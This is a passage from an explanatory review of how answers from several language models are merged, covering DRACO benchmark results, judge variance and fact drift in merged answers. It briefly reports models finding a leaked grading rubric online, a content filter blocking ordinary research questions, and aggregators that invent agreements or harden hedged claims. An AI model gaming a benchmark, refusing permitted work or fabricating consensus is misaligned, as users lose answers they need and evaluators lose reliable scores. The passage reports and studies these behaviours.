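Multi-Agent Verification found four in ten of the correct answers the vote had missed, but it still scored below the vote because it lost 10.9% of those the vote had right. SLM-MUX lost fewer correct answers but recovered very few. The test was slightly unfair to SLM-MUX, which normally starts by searching for models with complementary strengths. Lee and colleagues left that step out because it needs a set of problems with known answers.

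The new procedure beat the best single model by 1.8 to 4.3 points, depending on the group of models, when each method used a similar number of tokens. On the hardest problems, which reached the second round, it was right only 41.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% if the models' first choices had decided the answer. The evidence covers only maths and four fairly small models.

This method only selects from existing answers. Lee and colleagues didn't compare it with a trained aggregator like AggLM, which would be the strongest competing method that writes new answers. They did apply it to text produced by a Mixture-of-Agents, and final accuracy rose, so on some problems the text already contained the correct answer but the aggregator had returned a different one.

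## Do panels of today's strongest models beat the best model on the panel?

Research questions seldom have a final answer that a program can count votes on. In 2026, two groups tested merging on the same 100 research questions, both with strong models. In June, OpenRouter reported that panels of models with web search beat their best member by 3.7 to 8.3 points out of 100. In September, Wu and colleagues tested a panel that had to answer from memory, and its merged answers only tied with the best member's.

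### How DRACO scores an answer

Both tests used DRACO, a benchmark that researchers at Perplexity built from requests to the company's Deep Research product, which searches the web and writes long reports (*DRACO*, 2026). They sampled 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user had clicked thumbs-down or reacted badly to an answer. A language model then removed personal details, made the requests more specific, and discarded any that were vague, too broad or easy. The final 100 cover ten fields, including finance, law, medicine and product comparisons.

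One published example began as a few phrases about the industrial automation market, robot adoption, government initiatives and the projects big companies had won. The rewritten request asks for market data on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, the effects of the country's Vision 2030 plan, the value of contracts that Siemens and ABB won on two giant building projects, three lessons for a sales rep, and a link for every claim. A good answer needs many facts, so several models searching separately could plausibly find more of them than one model would.

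Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. For each task, one specialist drafted a rubric with a language model's help and another reviewed it. The researchers then used the rubric to grade Perplexity's own product. If the product scored above 90%, the task went back to the first specialist, which happened to about 45% of tasks. The finished rubrics average 39 criteria per question. About half check specific facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

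Each criterion has a weight. A desired point adds up to 20, while an error usually subtracts 10 to 25. Medical errors cost far more, from 50 for harmful clinical guidance to 500 for a dangerous recommendation. In Perplexity's scoring, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

100 × (total weight of all the criteria met) / (total weight of the positive criteria)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. OpenRouter followed this method. Wu and colleagues gave partial marks from 0 to 4 and let scores go below zero.

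The missing floor can noticeably change a system's average score. Suppose the positive criteria for a medical question add up to 300 points, and an answer earns 200 of them but also contains a dangerous recommendation with a 500-point penalty. Perplexity's formula gives the answer 0, and Wu and colleagues' gives it −100. Without the recommendation it would have scored 66.7 under either formula, so over 100 questions the recommendation lowers the system's average by 0.67 points under the first formula and 1.67 under the second. Some of the differences between systems below are smaller than that.

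Scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's researchers had three models grade the same answers, and their best system got 70.5% from Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% from GPT-5.2. The judges agreed on the order of the top systems but not on the full ranking, although the researchers conclude that the order stayed the same, and OpenRouter repeats this. Gemini put OpenAI's o3 research system 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Sonnet, which is also a Claude model, put Opus 9.3 points above o3, a difference of almost 15 points between the two judges.

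Scores from the two 2026 tests therefore can't be compared with each other, and only the gaps between scores within each test are informative. Wu and colleagues' panel had no web access but scored higher than every OpenRouter panel that could search, probably because of the partial marks and a different judge.

### OpenRouter's panels with web search

In OpenRouter's product, Fusion, each panel member first researches the question with tools for searching the web and opening pages, then writes an answer. Next, a model reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only some of them cover, which insights appear in only one, and what they all miss. OpenRouter calls this model the judge, although it doesn't score the answers or pick a winner. A final model call then writes the answer from that list.

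OpenRouter published two sets of results. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported the first on 29 May, and the company replaced most of the panels with newer ones in June. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times.

| Panel | Merged | Best member alone | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May** | | | |
| Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | 66.0% | 60.4% (GPT-5.5) | +5.6 |
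| Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.9% | 60.4% (GPT-5.5) | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.8% | 42.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | +21.8 |
| **June** | | | |
| Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 65.3% (Fable 5) | +3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 60.0% (GPT-5.5) | +8.3 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | 60.0% (GPT-5.5) | +7.6 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% | 58.8% (Opus 4.8) | +6.7 |
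| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 60.3% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | +4.4 |

The results for Opus and GPT-5.5 are the clearest. An Opus model merged the answers in May and June, and each time the result beat both the best panel member and Opus working alone (50.3% in May, 58.8% in June). So the gain can't come just from having a strong aggregator.

OpenRouter gives no margins of error. In Wu and colleagues' data, which also cover 100 questions, the 95% intervals for gaps between the merged answers and other systems usually extended 1 to 2 points either way. Repeated web research is probably noisier. A lead of 6 or 7 points is still hard to explain by chance, but a lead of less than 1 point could easily be chance.

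#### A third member that added nothing

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 43.5% alone in May, 17 points below GPT-5.5. Adding it to the panel left the score almost unchanged, at 65.9%. Thomas found that adding Gemini raised the panel's score by 2.4 points on academic questions and 1.6 on product comparisons, but lowered it by 2.7 on general knowledge and 1.6 on searches for hard-to-find facts. He concluded that one panel member can hold back the others in some fields.

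That seems like too much to read into this table. DRACO has between 6 and 20 questions in each field, so one poor answer can lower a field's average by a couple of points. In June, the same addition to a panel with Opus 4.8 raised the score by 0.7 points. The simplest reading is that the aggregator got little from a much weaker third member and mostly ignored it. That is a better result than in Li and colleagues' experiments with small models, where weak proposers often made the merged answer worse.

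#### The cheap panel's lead shrank

The result that looked best for merging in May came from a panel of three cheaper models. None of them scored above 42.0% alone, but together they reached 63.8%, beating every individual model in the test, including GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three, merged their answers.

By June, DeepSeek V4 Pro's solo score had risen from 40.6% to 60.3%, and Kimi K2.6's from 27.3% to 53.7%. The other three models with solo scores in both sets, GPT-5.5 and the two Geminis, changed by less than 2 points. The merged score hardly changed either, although the stronger Opus 4.8 now did the merging. So the panel's lead over its best member fell from 21.8 points to 4.4.

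OpenRouter called DeepSeek's June score surprising but didn't mention the old one. A problem, perhaps with the search tools, may have lowered the solo scores of DeepSeek and Kimi in May without affecting the same models on the panel. This is a guess, but it would explain why only the solo scores jumped. Either way, the 21.8-point lead isn't good evidence for merging. The June lead is more believable, but it may not come from merging alone, because Opus 4.8 was not on the panel and could add material of its own.

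#### Fable's seven missing questions

The highest score in the June set, 69.0%, came from merging answers from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. Fable 5 alone scored 65.3%. Its content filters blocked 7 of the 100 questions, and OpenRouter left those out of the average instead of substituting another model. OpenRouter's note about this covers both scores, so both seem to be averages over the other 93 questions, and the 3.7-point lead is a fair comparison.

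Comparisons with the other rows are less fair. If a system would score 10 points below its average on the seven blocked questions, leaving them out would raise its score by about 0.75 points. That would account for the Fable panel's whole lead over the three-model panel below it, which scored 68.3% on all 100 questions.

Leaving out the seven blocked questions also favours Fable in another way, because a user whose question is blocked gets no answer. If those questions were scored as zero, Fable alone would score 60.7%, about the same as GPT-5.5. When one model on a panel refuses, the panel could still use the others' answers. OpenRouter didn't measure this, but it is a practical reason to have a second model available, even without merging answers.

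#### Merging, or just more research?

Thomas credited the gains in May to the variety of the models but had not tested a panel made of one model. The June test did, by having Opus 4.8 merge two of its own answers. The two Opus runs scored 6.7 points higher than a single one, and replacing one of them with a GPT-5.5 run added 2.1 more. About three quarters of the mixed pair's gain over Opus alone was therefore possible without a second model. OpenRouter acknowledged that much of the improvement comes from the synthesis step.

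It could also come from the extra searching. OpenRouter gave every run the same tools and the same limit on tool calls, and suspected that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a higher limit. Two Opus runs together get twice as many calls. So the comparison is between one research run and two research runs followed by an analysis and a rewrite. A fairer test would also include a single Opus run with twice as many searches, or one that analyses and rewrites its own draft. OpenRouter didn't report either test, or results for a panel made only of GPT-5.5 or only of Fable.

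Some evidence suggests that a better research process can improve a single model's results as much as a panel does. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with ordinary search and code tools. The same model scored 70.5% inside Perplexity's Deep Research, which uses its own process for searching and writing, while reading only about 13% more text. With Opus 4.5, the difference was 20.5 points. These gains may be overstated, because Perplexity was testing its own product on its own benchmark and the search tools differed. Even so, they are at least as large as any lead in the June table.

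#### A leaked rubric and an interested party

During testing, OpenRouter discovered that models with web search were accidentally finding DRACO's grading rubric online. It blocked the sites that hosted the rubric before producing the June scores. The May post doesn't mention the problem, so access to the rubric may have raised some of the May scores, and a panel has more chances than a single model to find it.

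OpenRouter also profits if people believe the result, because it sells Fusion. According to its product page, *Fusion*, a request costs as much as all the model calls behind it combined.

#### A second vendor gets a similar score

Later in June, TrustedRouter's *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* (2026) reported 70.6% for a panel of strong models merged by Opus, 1.6 points above OpenRouter's best. TrustedRouter also sells a fusion service, but its code is on GitHub, so others can rerun the test.

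This confirms that such a pipeline can score around 70% on DRACO, but it is weaker evidence about the lead over a single model. TrustedRouter's chart has the same scores as OpenRouter's for Fable 5 alone (65.3%) and for OpenRouter's panels, so TrustedRouter apparently copied these and ran only its own panel. It lists the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with reasoning set to high, whereas Thomas had set it to low. A small change in the judge could account for 1.6 points.

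### Standard Council: the same answers, alone and merged

Wu and colleagues' experiment has a cleaner design than OpenRouter's because the judge graded the same answers that went into the merge. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered every question once, so a lucky answer from Claude would help both Claude's own score and the merged answer.

They call their merging system Standard Council. It adapts LLM Council, a program that Andrej Karpathy published in 2025, in which models review one another's anonymous answers before a "chairman" model writes the final one. Standard Council has no reviews. Grok 4.6, which isn't on the panel, works in two separate calls:

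1. As analyst, it reads the question and the three candidates, labelled A, B and C, and writes detailed notes.
2. As writer, it gets the question and the notes, but not the candidates, and writes the answer.

The notes' seven parts cover what the question requires, the candidates' claims and evidence, where the candidates agree or complement each other, where they disagree and how to settle it, calculations and assumptions, the sources they name, and a full outline of the answer. The analyst is told not to treat agreement between candidates as proof of a claim, and to keep useful points that only one candidate made. The notes average 7,150 words, longer than the answers.

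No model could search, so the analyst could not check claims against sources. It could only compare the candidates' claims and the support given for them.

The merged answers tied with Claude, scoring 70.98 to Claude's 70.52. They were within 2.5 points of Claude's in all ten fields, and none of those gaps was clearly different from zero. They earned slightly more credit for facts and depth and slightly less for citations, and they lost slightly more points for presentation.

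On 30 questions chosen in advance, a second judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored the merged answers an average of 0.33 points higher than Claude's, and the first judge, DeepSeek Flash, scored them 0.09 points higher. Both intervals included zero. The judges often disagreed about individual questions, but their averages were close.

Council beat the other two panel members by much more, 8.34 points for Gemini and about 6 for GPT. Someone using either of those models would have gained a lot from merging, but nearly as much from switching to Claude.

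### Does it help to analyse the candidates before writing?

OpenRouter and Wu and colleagues both separate the analysis from the writing. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version of this approach, built into software that routes requests to different models. This version extracts the same five kinds of information as Fusion, then makes a synthesis call. It also records which models took part, information that a hosted service mostly hides. vLLM cites OpenRouter's scores as encouragement but hasn't published its own benchmark.

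The case for analysing first is that a model writing directly from three long answers has to compare them, work out which figures refer to the same thing and settle the conflicts, all while producing readable prose. The drawback is that the writer sees only the analyst's notes. If Council's notes leave out a good point, the writer can recover it only from its own memory. However, the notes make it possible to trace the step at which a point was lost.

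The alternative is to merge in one call, as Mixture-of-Agents does. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on updating large models with new training over time, takes this route, with a prompt that asks for the merged answer immediately. When a model writes straight from the candidates, phrases about "combining" the responses can leak into the text, so the model has to answer as though it were addressing the user directly. It also has to follow only the formatting that the user asked for, not that of the candidates. *Thomson*'s program also shuffles the candidates. Council always lists GPT first, Gemini second and Claude last, so Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the order affected what the analyst kept.

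When Grok merged the same three candidates in a single call, its answers averaged 69.12, which was 1.87 points lower than Council's (interval 0.33 to 3.48). Analysing the candidates first therefore seems to help modestly. Council's answers also included more of the good points that only one candidate had made, 51.1% against 43.7%.

The win depends on which version of Grok merged the answers. The two merges ran three days apart, and xAI's servers labeled each answer with the model that wrote it. All 100 Council answers were labeled "grok-4.6-build", while 68 of the one-call answers had that label and 32 were labeled "grok-4.6". Wu and colleagues then looked at the 68 questions where the labels matched. The last row in this table follows from the other two.

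| Questions | Council's lead over the one-call merge | Wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +1.87 | 49 / 5 / 46 |
| The 68 with matching labels | −1.69 | 20 / 5 / 43 |
| The other 32 | about +9.4 | 29 / 0 / 3 |

When the labels matched, the one-call merge did better, and the interval for its lead (0.62 to 2.80 points) excludes zero. Council's entire advantage came from the 32 questions where a differently labelled Grok wrote the one-call answer, and Council won 29 of those. The most likely reason is that the model behind the second label was worse at this task or ran with different settings. This is unproven, because xAI doesn't explain what the labels mean. The 32 questions may also differ from the rest, and Wu and colleagues made the split only after they had the results.

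The second judge's scores don't settle the question either. On the 30 questions that judge graded, GLM scored Council 2.84 points above the one-call merge and DeepSeek scored it 2.49 points above, but both intervals include zero, and both judges graded the same answers with the same mixture of labels.

On present evidence, there is no good reason to think the analysis step improves the answer, and it triples the amount of text Grok writes during the merge. The extra text could be worth paying for if someone wants the notes to check the merge.

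The reversal also suggests that the simpler one-call merge might have beaten Claude, which Council only tied. If the one-call merge had kept its 1.69-point lead over Council on all 100 questions, it would have scored about 72.7, which is about 2 points better than Claude alone and roughly equal to oracle selection, at 72.35. Nobody has run that test, and extrapolating from 68 questions to 100 is risky.

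### Why the two tests disagree

Of the June panels, the one with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is the easiest to compare with Standard Council, because both models had scored near the top of that test.

| | OpenRouter, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Standard Council |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | No |
| Best member's lead over the others | 1.2 points | 5.7 and 7.9 points |
| Aggregator alone, compared with best member | 1.2 points below | 20.3 points below |
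| Grading | Met or not met, three passes | Marks from 0 to 4, one pass |
| Merged answer's lead over best member | +7.6 | +0.47 |

Search is probably the most important difference. Models that answer from memory learned from much of the same text, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' test, no candidate adequately covered 933 of the 3,519 desired points, and the merged answers covered only 21 of those. A panel without search has no way to find the rest. Models that search can find different pages, and even a second run of the same model will use different search terms. This is the best explanation for the 6.7 points Opus gained from merging with itself.

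The results on hard-to-find facts suggest the same thing. Council averaged 44.20 on these questions, among its worst results and below both GPT (46.53) and Gemini (47.07). In Thomas's test, the panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.9% on them, slightly above its average for all fields. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but that probably doesn't explain why these questions went from one of the worst fields to an ordinary one.

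The gap in strength between panel members may also matter. Claude was well ahead of the rest of Council's panel, like the best candidate on the lopsided panel in the worked example. But in May, GPT-5.5 was 10 points ahead of Opus 4.7, and their merged answer still beat GPT-5.5's by 5.6 points. When models can search, a weaker one can apparently find something the stronger one missed. The gap probably matters more when the models answer from memory.

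Council may also have scored lower because its aggregator, Grok, was weak. The interval for Council's lead over Grok is wide and lopsided, from 15 to 29 points, so a few very bad answers may explain part of Grok's low solo score. Still, a model that does this poorly on a subject is badly placed to decide which of three stronger models is right. OpenRouter's aggregators were mostly panel members with scores close to the best. Wu and colleagues didn't try Claude as the aggregator, which would have been the obvious way to improve on Claude.

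Claude was also a strong baseline in the tests by Wu and colleagues. They let it think at high effort and use up to 128,000 tokens on some questions, four times the limit for the other models. OpenRouter capped the number of searches its solo models could make, and the cap may have been too low for Opus. If so, the weaker baseline would inflate the leads OpenRouter reported for its panels, even if every score is accurate.

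Differences in grading probably explain the least. Each test compares systems graded by the same judge, and Wu and colleagues' second judge also found a tie. But a judge could favour merged answers in general, for example because they are longer or better organised, and OpenRouter's three passes with one judge would then repeat that preference.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would run one panel with and without search, and compare each merged answer with one from a solo model allowed as many searches as the whole panel. No one seems to have done this.

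### Panels with newer models

Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026. When Wu and colleagues generated Council's merged answers on 18 September, their panel was already behind the frontier. It included Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but not Anthropic's Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though all three were released within the same 72 hours, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have come out since then, and no published test seems to have merged their answers.

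The closest test is of agents and comes from a third vendor, LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many models. Its *Model Fusion* used 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an AI agent has to complete a job on a computer's command line, such as recovering a lost password or writing a file compressor. It compared Fable 5 working alone with a setup in which Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each proposed what to do next and Fable 5 merged the proposals. This merging happened at almost every step, so one task could involve several merges.

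Fable by itself solved 9 of the 21 tasks, and the panel solved 14. Eight tasks were solved by both, six only by the panel, and one only by Fable, because the panel ran out of time on it. LiteLLM warns that one run per condition can show only the direction of a difference. The 6-to-1 split supports that caution, because a split at least this uneven would come up about one time in eight if the two systems were equally good.

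LiteLLM didn't run Opus 5 or Kimi K3 alone, or a panel of three Fable 5 proposers. The mixed panel could therefore have solved the extra tasks because its models were different, because it made three attempts at each step, or because Fable took a second look before acting. Fable alone had run out of time on two of the six, so the panel also seems to have needed fewer steps, though each took much longer.

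Whether a panel of the newest models would beat its best member probably depends on how different their strengths are. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately in November on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a second model could help on mixed work. If the weak field is obvious from the question, a router could send those questions to another model instead of merging answers, and the user would pay for only one answer.

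## Which facts are lost, altered or invented in the merge?

Standard Council's answers tied with Claude's overall, but two answers with the same score can contain different facts. *Fact drift* is any change in claims between the candidate answers and the merged answer. An aggregator can omit a correct claim, drop a claim's qualification, or mix up claims about different things. It can also state a fact, or report an agreement, that no candidate supports.

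### Points that only one candidate made

Wu and colleagues measured losses using the 3,519 desired points in DRACO's rubrics. They counted a point as present in an answer if the judge scored that point at least 3 out of 4, then checked whether the merged answer kept the points present in the candidate answers.

| Candidates with the point | Number of points | Standard Council has it | One-call merge has it |
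|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Together, the candidates made 2,586 of the points, and Council's answers kept 88% of them. Of the 302 lost points, 205 had been made by only one candidate, even though the analyst was told to keep useful points of this kind. The one-call merge kept fewer points at every level, though the differently labelled Grok may explain some of the difference.

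The true losses are probably smaller than the 51.1% figure implies. The judge's marks are noisy, and a point it found in only one of three answers is more likely than most to have been credited by mistake. When the merged answer leaves out such a point, it is counted as lost even though no answer contained it.

### Two merges traced through the analyst's notes

Because Council saves the analyst's notes, Wu and colleagues could follow individual points from the candidates to the final answer. They published two cases, one where merging helped and one where it hurt. These are the judge's marks, out of 4, for the criteria they picked out:

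| Question | Criterion | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Employment figures | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Steel | Structure of tariffs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Steel | Opening year of a stadium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steel | Method for estimating missing data | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurance | Past claims to ask insurers about | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Insurance | Whether the budget is enough | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
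| Insurance | Ranking of insurers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first question asked for an analysis of New Zealand's structural steel market. The candidates scored 81.7, 58.9 and 67.6, and the merged answer scored 88.1. Each of the four steel criteria in the table was fully or mostly met by just one candidate, and the merged answer kept all four. GPT had given a weakly supported year-by-year table of employment, which the final answer presented as an estimated range and not as official data, as the analyst had instructed in the notes. The analyst also warned against averaging the candidates' figures for building projects where they were incompatible.

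The second question was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans on a budget of €15,000. The merged answer scored 57.4, just below the worst candidate (57.5) and well below the best (65.8). It lost marks in three ways:

- The analyst refused to rank any insurer as best without comparing the wording of the policies, so the final answer gave conditional advice where two candidates had given a ranking.
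- Two candidates had dealt clearly with the budget. The merged answer kept returning to its doubts about whether €15,000 would cover everything.
- The list of past claims to ask about survived almost word for word. The judge still gave it only 2, because the rubric wanted the user to request these as case studies under a nondisclosure agreement.

The aggregator was more cautious than the rubric required, and it wasn't ignoring a minority, since at least two candidates had made each of these points. Refusing to rank insurers without reading their policies is defensible, and a user might prefer it. The list of claims is counted among the 14 points that all three candidates made and Council "lost", although nearly all of its text is in the final answer.

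### Requirements that vanish where inputs meet

Some details are mandatory, such as a security rule for the final product. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such details survive when AI agents pass work to one another. Its 900 tasks come from software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. In 232 of them, one agent's instructions include a requirement with a unique label, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and a program checks how far the label travels through the team.

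In some teams the agents form a chain, and each reads the work of the one before. In others, several agents send their work to one agent, which combines it. The table gives the share of steps at which an agent received the label but left it out of its output.

| Model | Chain | Converging team |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% |
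| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% |

All four models lost the label more often in converging teams. In 90 of their 180 runs with such teams, the label didn't reach the end. In 47 of those 90, the combining agent received the label in at least one input but dropped it. In 22, the label was missing from all of that agent's inputs, and in the other 21 a later agent lost it.

In one task, an agent specified that every software image had to come from an approved private registry and marked this rule as a critical security constraint. A second agent's input didn't mention the rule. GPT 4.1 mini merged the two inputs into a complete deployment file that included the number of copies, the update strategy and the resource limits, but left out the rule. A check for completeness alone would have passed the file.

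The program looks for the exact label, so it may count a requirement as lost when an agent followed it without repeating the label. Mazumder and colleagues found none of the label's words in any of the 47 merged outputs, but a plan that correctly specified "97 days" wouldn't contain "RTN97DAYS" either. In both examples they describe in detail, though, the requirement itself was missing.

These rates probably don't carry over to an ordinary panel, where several models answer the same question and the aggregator also sees that question, including any constraints in it. Here the models are small, and each agent had a different job, so a requirement given to one agent could easily reach the combining agent only through that agent. The most similar panel is one that searches the web, where only one model may find a crucial page.

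### Claims that become more certain

A merge can also keep a claim but drop its "may" or "possibly". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The original sentence listed COPD, a lung disease, as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase gave COPD as the explanation.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with the original and judged which expressed more certainty. Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in radiology. Rewriting the scientific findings as news changed the certainty of up to 75% of sentences.

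Certainty is hard to judge, and the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical rater's were, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single judgement.

Whole documents are closer than single sentences to what an aggregator reads. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The method for matching claims between long texts was checked against human judgement much less than the sentence-level method.

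Larger models weren't reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but 44% for GPT-5.4-nano and 46% for the full GPT-5.4. Instructions helped a little. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of changed paraphrases of scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the errors roughly cancelled out in the average, though four sentences in ten were still wrong.

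Unlike these models, an aggregator has several candidates to draw on, so if one drops a hedge, another may still have it. No experiment here measured whether aggregators recover hedges this way, but the steel question shows that a merge can add a qualification as well as lose one.

### What repeated rewriting does

A layered Mixture-of-Agents rewrites its answers several times, so small changes could add up. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. Nearly all the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but the change in radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share whose certainty it lowered stayed about the same. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedging words as scientific ones, so each rewrite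 has more to remove.

Earlier experiments found drift in other properties. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used chains of translation. In one, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated an English news article into Thai and back, and new distortions appeared as it did so. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts from model to model and tracked their toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The texts tended to drift towards particular values, more strongly for toxicity than for length.

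In these chains, each model saw only the latest version of one text. Mixture-of-Agents is a milder case, because each layer reads several versions. ReM-MoA's memory of earlier attempts might limit the drift further, but Ping and colleagues measured accuracy, not what happened to individual claims.

### Facts attached to the wrong thing

A merged answer can also attribute a true fact to the wrong subject. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) studied AI agents that look at several products, flights or accounts, settle on one, and write an answer about it. They counted an error when the answer gave the chosen item a property the agent had seen on a different item, presented something the user had asked for as a property of the item, or contradicted what the agent had seen.

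Four models made such errors in all four areas tested. In customer service, 0.4% to 54.1% of runs contained an error, depending on the model and the kind of service. In shopping, 30% to 56% of the runs that chose a correct product still described it wrongly, but this overstates the everyday rate because the researchers deliberately used a sample rich in errors. Most of the shopping errors credited the product with a feature the user had asked for. For example, a user asks for a waterproof jacket, and the answer describes the chosen jacket as waterproof although the product page doesn't mention it.

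These agents combined their own observations, not other models' answers, but an aggregator faces the same difficulty when three candidate answers give figures for different years or different parts of an industry. The user's question is also in the aggregator's prompt and could leak into the answer in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues built a correction step that looks up what the agent had seen about the chosen item, then fixes or deletes unsupported claims. On shopping tasks, it cut the share of runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2% and reduced the number of claims by about a fifth. The detector that guides the correction also measured the result, with some manual checks, so the true improvement may be smaller. The detector reads the model's internal activations, so most users can't use it with closed models.

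### Agreements that no one reached

When candidate answers disagree and the prompt asks for one coherent answer, an aggregator may write a compromise that none of them contains. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) simulated a crisis committee of AI agents that had to divide a fixed budget. They fed the agents conflicting information to create deadlock, then had Gemini 3 Flash write the committee's conclusion from the full record.

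They measured *provenance fidelity*, the share of sentences in the conclusion that follow from the record:

fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

A ten-sentence conclusion with three supported sentences scores 0.3. The first drafts averaged 0.288 when conflict was high and 0.183 when it was low. Their remedy, the Active Provenance Gate, works like this:

1. A program collects the debate, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes into one fixed record.
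2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a conclusion from that record.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each sentence against the record and lists the unsupported ones.
4. If fidelity is below 0.95, Gemini 3 Flash revises the conclusion using the list. The loop has a limit of three iterations.
5. If the conclusion still fails, the program withholds it and publishes a report of the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

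Revision raised average fidelity to 0.617 under high conflict and 0.586 under low conflict, still far below the threshold. The gate therefore withheld 75% of the conclusions under high conflict and 60% under low conflict. That is a serious drawback for a system meant to help people decide, because most of the time the user gets a list of disagreements instead of a conclusion.

Users may prefer that to a false agreement. Masłowski and Chudziak showed the debates and both kinds of report to 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects. Two thirds found the ordinary conclusion more fluent and diplomatic. But in a scenario with a complete deadlock, 75.8% judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence, and trust in it was higher (3.27 out of 5, against 2.45). In a second scenario, about allocating energy, trust in the two reports was about equal.

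The experiment's design encouraged invented agreement. The prompt pushed Gemini 3 Flash towards consensus and gave it no way to report that there wasn't any. Allowing it to report this would be the simplest fix, but the paper didn't test that. A language model also assigned the fidelity scores, and no human checked them. The paper concludes that ordinary summaries work as intended when conflict is mild, yet its own first drafts had lower fidelity in that condition. Some of the low scores may just reflect a strict test, since a recommendation or a linking sentence seldom follows strictly from a record.

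The results depended heavily on which model checked the drafts. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own drafts, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 63.3% of the drafts that attempted impossible reconciliations, but still approved more than a third.

Another approach is to settle disagreements before writing any prose. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), the system first merges reviewers' opinions on each aspect of a product or work into one positive, negative or mixed verdict. A language model then puts each verdict into a sentence and joins the sentences into a paragraph, so it never has to reconcile conflicting opinions. This suits reviews, where opinions fit those three categories, but most research answers can't be sorted so simply.

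A merge can also invent facts when there are no conflicts to reconcile. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) split biographies into single claims and had Llama 3 8B merge claims back into text. If both steps had worked perfectly, all the claims in the new text would have been true, but only 92.7% to 94.4% were. The merge had caused the error in 5 of the 20 faulty texts examined. That suggests it invents one or two claims in every hundred, though 20 texts are enough for only a rough estimate. The two other models tested tended to leave claims out.

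### Does comparing answers remove errors?

If mistakes are scattered and correct facts recur, comparing several answers should filter out the mistakes. This works sometimes.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared single models with three ways of combining several copies of the same model: a panel with a moderator, a debate, and a layered design based on Mixture-of-Agents. Each system answered 200 items from each of three medical tasks and wrote a justification for each answer. A judge model split the justifications into single claims and counted the unsupported or contradictory ones.

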